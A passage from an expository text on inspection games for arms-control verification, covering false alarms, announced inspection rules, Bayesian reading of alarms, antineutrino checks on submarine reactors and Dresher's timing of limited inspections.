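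The next table repeats the calculation for a third level of precision and for an inspectee whose gain is four times its penalty, with b = 1 and f = 0.5 throughout.

| μ/σ | Least α that deters, d = 1 | Least α that deters, d = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 52% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 1.6% |

With d = 1, doubling the precision from μ/σ = 1 to 2 cuts false alarms by a factor of eight. False alarms barely raised the required detection probability in the earlier examples, but they matter here because an inspector with poor measurements can reach that probability only by accusing innocent parties so often that few states would tolerate it. At a false alarm rate of 52%, a compliant party is more likely than not to face an alarm.

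Deterrence is harder if a false accusation hurts the inspectee more than getting caught does, as Weissenberger assumed. With d = 4, b = 1 and f = 2, the required detection probability is 0.8 + 0.4α. If μ/σ = 2, the inspectee complies only when α is between about 21% and 40%. The inspector catches too few violators when α is lower, and false accusations leave the inspectee too little reason to comply when it is higher. If μ/σ = 1.5, no threshold deters a violation.

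The curve for material accountancy is concave, so each extra percentage point of false alarms raises the detection probability by less than the last. For f smaller than b, the curve therefore crosses the required level just once. Avenhaus and Krieger show that some tests have curves that are not concave. Such a curve could cross the required level several times, so an inspector would need to check the whole curve before concluding that every α above the first crossing deters.

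The choice of α also affects how often violations happen if the inspectee has to decide without knowing the threshold, as in Avenhaus and Zamir's model. The false-alarm probability is still α₀, but the inspectee now violates with some probability q. Suppose a false alarm costs the inspector e, and let s be the slope of the detection curve at α₀, the extra detection per extra unit of false alarms. The inspector has no wish to move its threshold when

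q = e/(e + (c − a)s).

With e = 1, a = 2 and c = 12, the probability of a violation is 6.4% when μ/σ = 1 and 1.4% when μ/σ = 2. If the inspector has no evidence and raises alarms at random, s = 1 and the probability is 9.1%.

A heavier penalty reduces violations in this model because it lets the inspector use a stricter standard of evidence, where the detection curve is steeper. Avenhaus and Zamir computed a two-period example with a small premium on early detection. In their example, the operator suffers the full penalty after any alarm, and the inspector's loss from an alarm is 80% of its loss from a missed diversion. As the penalty rose from 0.4 to 6 times the gain, the probability of a violation fell from 87% to 41%, and the false-alarm probability fell from 50% to 2%. But the probability that a violation took place and went undetected rose from 12% to a peak of 38%, then fell to 35%,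 because the inspector used much of the heavier penalty to avoid false alarms.

### Hiding a missing submarine reactor

A violator may also be able to lower the detection probability through arrangements the agreement allows. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets states withdraw highly enriched uranium from safeguards to fuel naval reactors. A state could say the uranium is aboard a submarine while using it for a weapon. Inspectors would want to confirm that the reactor is still there, but navies are reluctant to let them on board.

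Cogswell and Huber (2021), in *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors*, propose placing a detector beneath a submarine's berth to count antineutrinos. A reactor's fission products keep emitting these particles after shutdown, and only another reactor can imitate the emission. If the submarine had no reactor, the count would be too low and would trigger an alarm.

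The count would also reveal how hard the reactor had run on its last patrol, and so roughly how far the submarine had travelled. To protect this information, the host may move the detector anywhere between 5 and 7.1 metres from the reactor without telling the inspector. The signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the host can cut it by up to half.

Cogswell and Huber set the false-alarm probability at 5% and looked for detectors that would reveal a missing reactor at least 90% of the time. They describe both targets as standard safeguards practice. With b = 1 and f = 0.5, these two probabilities would deter any inspectee whose gain is at most 8.75 times its penalty. In their simulations, a detector of about 100 kg met both targets for a submarine alone at its berth for two months.

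Two submarines side by side are much harder to check, because antineutrinos from the neighbour's reactor also reach the detector under the boat whose reactor may be missing. Each boat needs a detector, and the host can place each one near or far. The inspector does not know which of the four arrangements the host has chosen, so it must make separate assumptions about the distances to predict the counts from a boat with a reactor and a boat without one. Cogswell and Huber have it make the most cautious assumption in each case. For one example with fixed detector masses, they report the following detection probabilities, all at a 5% false-alarm rate.

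| Detector under the inspected boat | Detector under its neighbour | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| near | far | 98% |
| near | near | 93% |
| far | far | 31% |
| far | near | 4% |

If the host can choose the fourth arrangement, the other three are irrelevant to deterrence. At a detection probability of 4%, the test is less likely to raise an alarm when a reactor is missing than when it is present. Secrecy makes this possible, since detection in the example is 100% with the same far-near arrangement and correct assumptions about the distances.

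The inspector makes these cautious assumptions because the false alarm rate also depends on what the inspectee does. In material accountancy, the only way to comply is to remove nothing. But a host that has kept the reactor in its submarine can lawfully place the detectors in any of the four arrangements, some of which make the submarine look more like an empty one. To keep false alarms to the promised maximum of 5%, the inspector has to allow for the compliant arrangement that looks most suspicious, which also helps a dishonest host.

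Cogswell and Huber consider two remedies. The first is to place detectors of one to two tonnes under each submarine, which restores the detection probability to 90% even in the worst arrangement. These detectors must be more than ten times as heavy as those needed when there is no neighbouring submarine. The second is to measure each submarine alone at a dedicated berth for about six days. One detector of about a tonne can then serve a whole fleet, and after a submarine's third patrol the measurement takes about a day. This gives the navy less freedom over where it parks its submarines, but it removes the violation method that made the larger detectors necessary. Both estimates assume that dividing the detector into small cells suppresses background signals as calculated, which experiments had confirmed for only one of the main sources of background.

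## Why announcing the inspection rule in advance changes the outcome

In the simplest inspection game, each party chooses without knowing what the other will do, and the inspectee violates the treaty 10% of the time. The inspector can prevent those violations by announcing how often it will inspect and then keeping to that rate. Game theorists call this *inspector leadership*. It is a Stackelberg game, in which one party commits to a strategy and the other, knowing that strategy, chooses its best reply.

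### The same example with an announced rate

In the earlier example, the inspectee gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 if caught. The inspector loses 1 whenever it inspects, and its inspections are always accurate. It loses 12 if it misses a violation. If it catches one, it loses 2 on top of the 1 for inspecting.

Suppose the inspector announces a 21% chance of inspection. A violation is then worth 0.79 × 1 − 0.21 × 4 = −0.05 to the inspectee, so it complies, and the inspector pays only for its inspections. At 19%, a violation is worth 0.05, and the inspectee violates for certain. The table compares these rates with the game in which both parties choose at the same time.

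| | Simultaneous choice | 19% announced | 20% announced | 21% announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection probability | 20% | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| Violation probability | 10% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Inspector's expected payoff | −1.2 | −10.29 | −0.2 | −0.21 |
| Inspectee's expected payoff | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Announcing the 20% rate cuts the inspector's expected loss from 1.2 to 0.2 without any extra inspections. The inspectee is no worse off, because in the simultaneous game, too, it could expect to gain no more from violating than from complying.

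An inspector loses much more by setting the rate slightly too low than by setting it too high. A rate of 25% lowers the inspector's payoff by only 0.05 compared with the minimum rate, and it would still deter an inspectee whose gain was a third larger than the inspector had estimated.

Announcing the rate also lets the inspector benefit from a heavier penalty, which it cannot do in the simultaneous game. If the penalty doubles from 4 to 8, the inspector can cut its inspections from 20% to about 11% and the inspectee will still comply.

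These results depend on the inspector preferring compliance, a condition von Stengel states explicitly. Suppose an inspectorate is funded by fines, earns 3 for each violator it catches and bears none of the harm from those it misses. At a rate just under 20%, it would earn almost 0.6 on average from an inspectee that violates, but inspecting one that complies would cost it 0.2. It would therefore do best to announce a rate just low enough for violations to continue.

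### Why an indifferent inspectee complies

At exactly 20%, the inspectee gets 0 whether it complies or violates. Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee would choose what is better for the inspector, which is to comply. He noted that if it did not, the inspector could get almost the same payoff by inspecting slightly more often.

Von Stengel uses this observation to show that the inspectee must comply at 20% in equilibrium. If the inspectee violated at 20%, the inspector would rather announce 20.1%, which makes compliance strictly better. But 20.01% would also be enough with less inspection, as would 20.001%, so the inspector would have no best announcement and there would be no equilibrium. In practice, an inspector would add a small margin and would not have to rely on the inspectee complying when indifferent.

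An inspectee might try to change the announcement by declaring that it will violate even if the announced rate is 50%. It would lose 1.5 on average by carrying out this threat, so the inspector has no reason to believe it. To exclude such bluffs, Avenhaus and Okada look for a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which the inspectee must choose its best reply to every rule the inspector could announce, including rules the inspector never announces.

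### From announced rates to announced tests

Maschler's inspector had a limited number of infallible inspections to use over many periods. *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* (Kilgour and Brams, 1992) models inspections that can miss a violation. When the two sides choose simultaneously, the game has three possible equilibria, and the inspectee is not certain to comply in any of them. When the inspector moves first, it can deter violations with certainty by announcing its strategy and credibly committing to it, provided that its detection probability is above a threshold.

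The two-by-two example also has three possible outcomes if inspections can miss violations. Suppose an inspection detects a violation half the time. If both sides choose at the same time, the inspector inspects 40% of the time and the inspectee violates 20% of the time. If the inspector instead announces the 40% rate in advance, the inspectee complies.

If an inspection detects only 15% of violations, however, the inspectee expects to gain 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25 from a violation even under constant inspection. It therefore violates for certain, and the inspector always inspects to limit the damage. If the detection probability is below 10%, inspections are not worth their cost, so the inspector never inspects. With these payoffs, no announcement can deter violations if the detection probability is below 20%.

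Avenhaus and Okada extended inspector leadership to tests that can raise false alarms. In their model, the inspector announces the whole test procedure, including which readings will trigger an alarm, and they say that various international safeguards systems work this way. In the earlier material-accountancy example with b = d = 1, f = 0.5 and a diversion twice the size of the measurement error, announcing the threshold reduces the violation probability from 1.4% to zero and leaves the false-alarm probability at about 2.4%. If the inspector loses 1 from a false alarm, the inspector's expected loss falls from about 0.12 to 0.024.

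An inspector could also announce that it will randomly ignore its detector some of the time. Weissenberger attributes a model of this kind to Brams and Kilgour and shows that adjusting the alarm threshold is always better when the detection curve has the usual shape. In the accountancy example, a detector with a fixed false-alarm probability of 5% catches 64% of diversions. Consulting it 80% of the time would still deter the operator and would reduce the overall false-alarm probability to 4%, but adjusting the threshold would reduce it to 2.4%.

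The leadership model also fits the behaviour of most inspected parties better than the simultaneous game does. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter of the book *Compliance Quantified*, notes that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases. This is only weak evidence for the model, since undetected violations go unrecorded and many states may have no wish to cheat.

### The inspector's temptation to relax

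An inspector that has persuaded the inspectee to comply would be better off if it stopped inspecting. In the example, it would save 0.2 per period on average, and the inspectee would keep complying as long as it believed the announced rate. But an inspectee that foresees this will not believe the announcement, and both parties will then be playing the simultaneous game again.

Weissenberger acknowledges this problem in his model of a nuclear test treaty. Once the other side complies, the inspecting state would do best never to issue a challenge. The solution is therefore not a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and he has to assume that the inspecting state sticks to its original plan.

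An inspector can break its promise by skipping inspections or by ignoring alarms. In a treaty between major powers, it may be more tempted to ignore alarms, because making a public accusation can have far worse consequences than carrying out an inspection. The inspector can even use the model to justify ignoring an alarm, by arguing that if the announced rule works, the inspectee has complied and any alarm must be false.

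### What could hold the inspector to its promise

A treaty can remove the inspector's choice of whether to inspect. Avenhaus and Krieger report that the international community agrees on the frequency and procedures of the IAEA's interim inspections and funds them accordingly. If the agency can spend that money only on inspections, it saves nothing by skipping one.

The drawback of announcing the inspection rule in advance is rigidity. For a store of spent nuclear fuel with 100 sealed casks, Avenhaus and Krieger calculate that one interim visit a year to check 84 seals gives the same expected detection time as three visits to check 46 seals each. The single visit is cheapest in their simple cost model, but they concede that such calculations do not match the agency's practice, because the number of visits is already fixed.

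A treaty mandate can ensure that inspections take place more easily than it can ensure a response to an alarm. The treaty can require inspectors to report every alarm, but governments usually decide what happens next, and they may have reasons to avoid a confrontation.

An independent inspectorate can help because its incentives differ from those of the governments it serves. A government may regard an inspection as an expense or a diplomatic irritation, while an inspectorate exists to carry it out. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, point out that an enforcement agency can commit itself through contracts with its employees, because it must then pay them whether or not they inspect. But an independent inspectorate can also have bad incentives. If it depends on the inspected states for its budget, for example, it may be reluctant to accuse them.

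Automatic procedures further reduce the inspector's temptation to depart from the announced rule. If counters built into AI chips report continuously at almost no cost, the inspector has little to gain by switching them off. The inspector could also program the system to send each alarm to all treaty members, so that no single government could suppress one. An automatic follow-up investigation would prevent the inspector from ignoring an alarm, and it is safer than automatic sanctions, which would punish innocent parties as well as guilty ones.

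An inspector may also keep its promise because it wants to protect its reputation. In the example, skipping a planned inspection saves 1. If the inspectee found out and stopped believing the announcement, the inspector would lose 1.2 per period instead of 0.2. The extra loss would cancel the saving after one period and leave the inspector worse off from then on.

Announcing the rule works only if others can tell when the inspector has skipped an inspection. An inspector that keeps to an announced 20% chance of visiting in each period will make no visits in ten consecutive periods about 11% of the time. One that has secretly halved that chance will make none about 35% of the time, so ten periods without a visit are weak evidence that the inspector has broken the rule. Even after twenty periods, the figures are about 1% and 12%. The inspected state is also unlikely to complain about too few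 inspections, so other treaty members would have to check the inspector's record.

Von Stengel describes a more direct remedy, using a "roulette wheel" or similar device to decide in each period, with a verifiable probability, whether to inspect. For example, the inspector could draw its dates by lot in front of witnesses who keep them secret until the end of the year. The witnesses could then confirm that the inspector used the promised probability and made every visit.

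### When flexibility is better than commitment

An inspector that can commit to a rule in advance may still prefer not to. Leshem and Tabbach consider an enforcer that sees how serious an offence is before deciding how thoroughly to investigate, such as an environmental agency that can see the size of an oil spill before it looks for the polluter. If the agency has promised to investigate every spill equally, it will spend too much on small ones. Without that promise, polluters have a reason to keep their spills small to avoid a thorough investigation.

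In one model, the enforcer does better without committing in advance when the sanction is low enough, because more investigation then does little to discourage offenders. Commitment is more valuable when the cost of additional detection rises slowly. In both cases, the enforcer does better than it would if the two sides chose simultaneously.

Leshem and Tabbach argue that an offender can lead too, and that it doesn't need to announce anything because it can commit the offence in plain view. This challenges the usual view, taken by Avenhaus and colleagues in their 2002 survey, that only the inspector can lead.

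Leshem and Tabbach's case for waiting has less force for secret violations, since the inspector cannot adjust its effort to a violation it has not seen. It also assumes that the enforcer can only commit to the same level of investigation for every offence, whereas an announced alarm rule already makes the response depend on the evidence. Their case is more relevant when a state openly exceeds a treaty limit by a small amount and the other members have to decide how strongly to react.

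### What to announce and what to keep secret

The inspector should announce the inspection probability without revealing which sites or periods it has drawn. Suppose it inspects in 20% of periods, as promised, but publishes the dates in advance. The inspectee will comply on those dates and violate in every other period. The inspector's average loss per period rises from 0.2 to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 12 = 9.8. If the inspector has a limited number of visits, an inspectee that counts past inspections may also know when none are left.

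Whether publishing the test helps the operator depends on the test. In the earlier example with eight monthly balances, knowing that the inspector uses the cumulative test does not help the operator, because every diversion schedule is equally likely to escape it. But an operator that knew the inspector was using the test designed for a diversion in the first month would wait until the eighth month to divert material, when the detection probability is only 6%.

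Keeping the inspection rule secret can weaken deterrence, because an inspectee is deterred only by the detection probability it believes it faces. If the inspector's classifier catches 95% of violations but the inspectee thinks it catches 10%, the inspectee may violate anyway. The inspector would need to demonstrate how well the classifier works without revealing how to evade it.

A secret lottery between tests can sometimes deter a violation that an announced test would not. Suppose there are two ways to violate an agreement and two classifiers, each of which catches a different method 90% of the time and the other method 30% of the time. If the inspector announces which classifier it will use, the inspectee chooses the method that classifier detects poorly, and the detection probability is 30%. If the inspector publishes both classifiers but secretly tosses a coin to choose between them,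 the detection probability is 60% for either method. When the gain from an undetected violation equals the penalty for a detected one and false alarms are negligible, deterrence requires a detection probability of 50%, so only the secret draw deters the violation. The advantage disappears if the inspectee can find a third method that both classifiers miss.

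## What an alarm shows when most parties comply

Suppose a test detects 95% of violations and has a false-alarm probability of 5%. The probability that an inspectee who triggers an alarm has broken the treaty depends on both these rates and how common violations are, so it need not be 95%.

If 1% of 10,000 inspectees violate, the test raises an alarm for 95 of the 100 violators and for 495 of the 9,900 that comply. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, point to a real violation. If 0.1% violate, the figure is about 2%. Bayes' rule gives the general formula, where q is again the probability of a violation:

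P(violation given an alarm) = q(1−β)/(q(1−β) + (1−q)α).

The rule is easier to use with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by (1−β)/α, the *likelihood ratio*, which is 19 for this test. Odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99. An alarm is more likely to be true than false only if more than 5% of inspectees are violating.

Successful deterrence therefore makes alarms less credible. If the treaty works so well that everyone complies, every alarm is false.

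Bayes' rule also explains why two governments can reasonably disagree about the same alarm. A government that put the chance of a violation at 0.1% before the alarm should raise it to 2%, and one that started at 20% should raise it to 83%. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, makes this point about American disputes over Soviet compliance. In 1987 the Reagan administration alleged twelve actual or likely Soviet violations, and the Arms Control Association, a private group, answered each one. O'Neill counts six where the two sides differed mainly over the facts.

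### What happens if the inspector ignores improbable alarms

How likely a violation must be before the inspector should respond depends on what each mistake costs. As before, the inspector loses e from a false accusation, a from a violation it catches and c from one it misses. If the probability of a violation after the alarm is P, responding costs Pa + (1−P)e on average and ignoring the alarm costs Pc. Responding is better when

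P > e/(e + c − a).

With e = 1, a = 2 and c = 12, the minimum is 1/11, or 9.1%. An inspector that uses the 95% test should respond to an alarm if 1% of inspectees violate, but not if 0.1% do.

This reasoning assumes a fixed violation rate, but inspectees who know that the inspector ignores alarms when violations are rare have no reason to keep violations rare. With these costs, the inspector stops responding when the violation rate falls below 0.52%. Suppose the inspectee's payoffs are d = 1, b = 4 and f = 1, so that it complies if every alarm brings a response. The only equilibrium violation rate is then 0.52%, with the inspector responding to about 21% of alarms.

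Friedman and Wickelgren (2006), in *Bayesian Juries and The Limits to Deterrence*, found the same kind of floor in a model of criminal trials. If jurors use Bayes' rule and have imperfect information, convictions are hard to obtain when crime is very rare, so some crime always remains. Better evidence can lower this floor, but even an unlimited penalty cannot.

A stricter standard of proof raises the floor on the violation rate. If governments respond only when an alarm is at least 50% likely to be true, the 95% test cannot hold the rate below 5%. If they require 90%, the floor is 32%. Cutting the false-alarm probability to 0.1% while keeping detection at 95% would lower these floors to 0.1% and 0.9%.

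### Why a better test can give more ambiguous evidence

O'Neill argued that American officials in the 1980s were wrong to aim for verification systems that would leave little doubt about Soviet compliance. With a better test, the inspector has more reason to trust suspicious evidence, but also more reason to think that the other side would not have dared to cheat. The second effect can be larger, so an alarm from a better test can leave the inspector less sure that the other side cheated.

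In his model, the inspectee knows how much it would gain from an undetected violation, but the inspector knows only the range of possible gains. The inspectee first decides whether to violate. The inspector then sees the evidence and decides whether to accuse, and it cannot commit to accusing in advance. In the main example, a caught violator loses 1, the gain is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a false accusation costs the inspectee nothing. The inspector considers accusing a compliant inspectee as bad as failing to accuse a violator, so it accuses when it thinks a violation is more likely than not.

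O'Neill compares two tests that each return a reading of either "guilty" or "innocent".

| | Original test | Improved test |
|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" reading after a violation | 30% | 76% |
| "Guilty" reading after compliance | 20% | 10% |
| Violation probability in equilibrium | 53% | 12% |
| Probability of a violation given "guilty" | 63% | 50% |
| Probability of a violation given "innocent" | 50% | 3% |

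The improved test prevents most of the violations, but a "guilty" reading now leaves the inspector completely unsure. The inspector accuses after 62% of these readings, whereas with the original test it accuses after every "guilty" reading and occasionally after an "innocent" one. Even so, with these numbers the improved test raises the inspector's expected payoff by 0.77, which is more than three quarters of the loss from a false accusation.

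The extra ambiguity arises only if the inspectee knows about the improvement. If the inspector introduced the better test in secret and violations stayed at 53%, a "guilty" reading would be 90% likely to be correct. The 50% figure also depends on the inspector's payoffs. If missing a violation were ten times as bad as a false accusation, the improved test would reduce the probability of guilt after a "guilty" reading from 15% to 9%. Alarms would again become less credible, but the inspector would be fairly confident that they were false instead of being unsure either way.

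In another of O'Neill's examples, a better test leads to more cheating. The test's detection probability rises from 44% to 46% and its false-alarm probability falls from 20% to 10%, but the violation probability rises from 12.5% to 14.3%. The inspector sometimes accuses even after an "innocent" reading. With the new test, such a reading is stronger evidence of compliance, so the inspector accuses less readily after one. False accusations of compliant parties fall from 24% to 10%, while the chance of accusing a violator falls by half a percentage point, which is enough to tempt a few more inspectees to cheat. Both sides still prefer the new test.

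In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash near southern Africa that resembled a nuclear explosion. The sea there was so rough that some commentators doubted the flash was a test. One objection is that a state might choose a rough sea precisely because nobody would suspect a test there. In O'Neill's model, however, a higher cost of cheating always makes violations less likely and leads the inspector to demand stronger evidence, so the rough sea is still a reason for doubt.

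### An inspectee of unknown type

Weissenberger asks how an inspector should set its alarm threshold when it does not know which kind of party it faces. The party may be a *complier*, which always complies, a *violator*, which always violates, or a *deterrable* inspectee, which complies only if the test is good enough.

The inspector has three main options. It can use the deterrence threshold, which keeps false alarms as low as possible while making a deterrable inspectee comply. It can give up on deterrence and use a Bayesian threshold, which treats the violation rate as fixed and minimises the average loss from violations and false alarms. Or it can accept every declaration of compliance without verifying it.

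Suppose first that there are no violators, and let t be the probability that the inspectee is deterrable. At the deterrence threshold everyone complies, so the inspector loses only eα from false alarms. Without verification, the deterrable inspectee violates and the inspector loses tc. The deterrence threshold is therefore better than no verification when

t > eα/c.

In the earlier accountancy example, where the diversion is twice the measurement error, b = d = 1, and f = 0.5, the deterrence threshold produces false alarms 2.4% of the time. With the same inspector costs as above, deterrence beats no verification if t is above about 0.2%. The table shows the inspector's expected loss per 1,000 inspectees under all three options.

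| Probability that an inspectee is deterrable | Deterrence threshold | Bayesian threshold | No verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24 | 11.5 | 12 |
| 0.5% | 24 | 51 | 60 |
| 1% | 24 | 92 | 120 |

When t is 0.1%, false accusations among the 999 compliers would do more harm than the single violation that the deterrence threshold prevents. The Bayesian threshold requires much stronger evidence, so inspectors using it catch only about 10% of violations but accuse just one complier in 2,000. The deterrence threshold becomes the best of the three once t is slightly above 0.2%.

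In Weissenberger's model, not verifying is strictly best only if t is below eα/c and catching a violation repairs none of the damage (a = c). Otherwise the inspector can always gain a little by setting a very high threshold, which catches a few violations with almost no false alarms. This result matters less in practice because the model leaves out the cost of running the test. At t = 0.1%, the Bayesian threshold saves only 0.5 per 1,000 inspectees, so even a very cheap test might not be worth using.

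Violators change the calculation because the inspector cannot influence them. If every inspectee is either a violator or a complier, the test's only benefit is catching violations, so a given threshold is worth using only if an alarm has more than a 9.1% chance of being true, the same minimum as before. If some inspectees can be deterred, a test can be worth using even if every alarm is false, because it can prevent violations.

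A substantial share of violators can also justify more alarms than deterrence requires. In the accountancy example, if 5% of inspectees are violators and the rest are deterrable, the inspector does best to raise the false-alarm probability from 2.4% to about 9%. This increases detection from 51% to 75%, and the deterrable inspectees still comply. If nearly everyone is a violator, the best policy may be to challenge every party without looking at the evidence, a policy Weissenberger equates with having no treaty.

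Weissenberger wrote in 1991, when some American specialists were arguing that better relations with the Soviet Union made strict verification less necessary. His model supports their argument if the other side is likely enough to comply without being deterred. With the costs used here, however, the inspector would have to be about 99.8% sure of that. Few governments could be so sure of a rival for the life of a treaty, during which the rival might change.

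### Poor intelligence and the decision to attack

The probability of guilt matters most when the response is violent and irreversible. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a state that may secretly build a nuclear bomb and an enemy that may destroy its facilities. The enemy's intelligence system reports "bomb" or "no bomb" and is equally accurate whether or not the state has one. The state can prove its innocence by opening its facilities, but it may find this humiliating or dangerous, and the enemy does not know how much this would hurt the state. If the state refuses, the enemy must decide whether to attack on the intelligence alone.

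When intelligence is less accurate, the enemy can become more willing to attack, because it knows the state is more likely to build a bomb if the bomb is easier to hide.

The change happens at a critical level of accuracy, the minimum that satisfies the earlier deterrence condition. In their example, the payoffs correspond to d = 0.85, b = 0.15 and f = 0.05. If the enemy attacks after every "bomb" report and never otherwise, the state is deterred when accuracy is at least 85.7%. The next table applies the formulas of Jelnov and colleagues to these payoffs, for a state that keeps its facilities closed.

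| Accuracy of the intelligence | 60% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State builds a bomb | 63% | 82% | 6% | 1% |
| Enemy attacks after "bomb" | 100% | 100% | 90% | 86% |
| Enemy attacks after "no bomb" | 73% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Enemy attacks if there is no bomb | 84% | 50% | 4% | 1% |

Below the critical level of accuracy, attacking after every "bomb" report is not enough to deter the state, so the enemy also attacks after some "no bomb" reports. It may then destroy the facilities of an innocent state even though its intelligence was correct. Above the critical level, the state rarely builds, so a "bomb" report is often false and the enemy sometimes doesn't attack after receiving one. The probability that such a report is true stays at 53% whether accuracy is 95% or 99%. This figure depends only on the enemy's payoffs, because it is the probability that makes attacking and not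 attacking equally good for the enemy.

Better intelligence can increase bomb-building. As accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the state builds more often because a "no bomb" report becomes more reassuring, so the enemy attacks less often after one. Cheating increased in O'Neill's second example for the same reason. Jelnov and colleagues also find that better intelligence never makes the state worse off, because it reduces the risk of attack. But it can make the state less willing to open its facilities, since an innocent state has less need to prove its innocence.

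The critical level is above 50%, and the aggressive behaviour can occur, only if the temptation is large enough that d is greater than b − f. These results also require that the enemy cannot commit to a rule in advance or check a report before acting on it. Jelnov and colleagues contrast their model with inspection games in which an audit can establish the facts before anyone is punished. A treaty that provides for such an audit avoids much of the danger.

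Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, had already derived several "paradoxes of information" about how changes in verification affect cheating. A later model in *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018) adds a "provocateur", a state for which f is negative: it would welcome an unjustified attack because being attacked would win it sympathy at home and abroad.

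Even very accurate intelligence may fail to prevent an attack on an innocent state. An ordinary state without a bomb opens its facilities to avoid an attack. A state that refuses is therefore either an ordinary state with a bomb or a provocateur, which never builds one and wants to be attacked. When provocateurs are rare and ordinary states are strongly tempted to build, refusal is such strong evidence of a bomb that an intelligence report of "no bomb" may not outweigh it. In one example, the intelligence is 90% accurate and the enemy believes there is a 14% chance that it faces a provocateur. The enemy attacks after half of all "no bomb" reports, so it sometimes attacks a provocateur.

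Jelnov and colleagues use Saddam Hussein's Iraq in 2003 to illustrate both models. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but did not cooperate fully with inspectors. The case fits the models but does not confirm them. Jelnov and colleagues acknowledge other explanations in their 2017 paper, including evidence that Saddam did not believe the United States would invade.

### Choosing a rule for responding to alarms

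An inspector that responds only to the probability of guilt can weaken deterrence in two ways. It may ignore alarms once violations become rare, as in the trial model. It may also accuse parties for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Suppose that 30% of states with a certain kind of government cheat. Accusing all of them might be worthwhile by the calculation above, but it would give none of them a reason to comply, because they would be accused either way. *Machine Learning and Deterrence* (Chen and Sigstad, 2022) shows that a related problem arises in law, where basing decisions on machine predictions can weaken the incentive to obey even if the predictions reduce both kinds of error.

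To maintain deterrence, the inspector should use an alarm rule that depends on evidence of what the inspectee did, and should not relax it because recent alarms were false. O'Neill doubted that a government would keep to such a rule when it wanted to preserve the treaty and believed the accused was innocent, which is the commitment problem again.

A follow-up investigation makes the rule easier to keep. Suppose every alarm from the 95% test leads to a second check, which confirms 80% of real violations and 10% of false alarms, with errors independent of the first test's. If 1% of inspectees violate, the probability of guilt rises from 16% after the alarm to 61% after confirmation. Governments that insist on a 50% probability of guilt before they punish anyone could then hold violations down to about 0.7%, compared with 5% with the first alarm alone.

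As in the earlier follow-up example, the second check also lets some violators escape and cuts the overall detection probability to 76%. With b = 1 and f = 0.5, the largest gain that the test can deter falls from 18.5 to about 3.2 times the penalty. The inspector can recover some of this deterrence by making the second check harder to fool, but requiring a third or fourth confirmation helps little if each one gives the violator another chance to escape.

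The decision to investigate should thus follow from the deterrence condition and apply to every alarm, however unlikely a violation seems. The probability of guilt should matter more in choosing the response, especially if it would be hard to reverse. The two considerations still conflict when violations are very rare. If only 0.1% of inspectees violate, a party that fails both checks is 87% likely to be innocent, and a government that refuses to punish it will have to find better evidence or accept more violations.

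## Spreading a limited number of inspections over time and sites

An inspectorate usually has a fixed number of visits to make in a year, so an inspectee can count them and know after the last one that nobody will check again until the next year. In a 1962 memorandum, Dresher worked out how an inspector should time a fixed number of visits against an inspectee that will violate at most once. An inspector with several states or sites to watch has a similar problem, because inspecting one leaves less effort for the others.

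### One inspection in two periods

In Dresher's game, the inspector gets +1 for catching a violation, 0 if the inspectee complies throughout and −1 for missing a violation. The game is zero-sum, so d = b = 1 for the inspectee. The inspector catches a violation if and only if it inspects in the period when the violation happens.

Suppose there are two periods and one inspection. If the inspector uses its inspection in period 1, an inspectee that has complied so far can violate safely in period 2. If the inspector waits, it will inspect in period 2 and the inspectee will comply. The table shows the inspector's payoff for each pair of choices in period 1.

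| | Inspectee complies in period 1 | Inspectee violates in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects in period 1** | −1 | +1 |
| **Inspector waits** | 0 | −1 |

If the inspector inspects in period 1 with probability p, its expected payoff is −p against an inspectee that complies in that period and p − (1−p) = 2p − 1 against one that violates. These are equal when p = 1/3, so the inspector inspects in period 1 with probability 1/3, and the value of the game to it is −1/3. It usually waits because an early inspection leaves the inspectee free to violate undetected in period 2. The inspectee also violates in period 1 with probability 1/3. Over the whole game, the inspectee violates with probability 5/9, and the inspector catches a violation with probability 1/9.

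The inspectee has an advantage because it sees the visits. If it had to choose when to violate without knowing whether the inspector had already come, the inspector could pick one of the two periods by coin toss. A violation in either period would then have a 50% chance of detection and an expected payoff of 0, no better than complying.

### More periods and more inspections

Write v(n, m) for the inspector's expected payoff when n periods and m inspections remain. The first period again gives a two-by-two table. A violation still ends the game with +1 or −1, but if the inspectee complies, the game continues with one period fewer. It is then worth v(n−1, m−1) if the inspector has used an inspection and v(n−1, m) if it has not. Solving the table as before gives the recursion

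v(n, m) = [v(n−1, m) + v(n−1, m−1)]/[2 + v(n−1, m) − v(n−1, m−1)].

The starting values are v(n, 0) = −1, because an inspectee facing no more inspections violates, and v(n, m) = 0 when the inspector has enough inspections for every remaining period. For two periods and one inspection, the recursion gives (0 − 1)/(2 + 0 + 1) = −1/3.

Dresher also found a direct formula. Let C(n, i) be the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, and let S(n, m) be the sum C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m). Then

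v(n, m) = −C(n−1, m)/S(n, m),

and the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability S(n−1, m−1)/S(n, m). With three periods and one inspection, for example, the value is −2/4 and the inspector starts with a 25% chance of inspecting.

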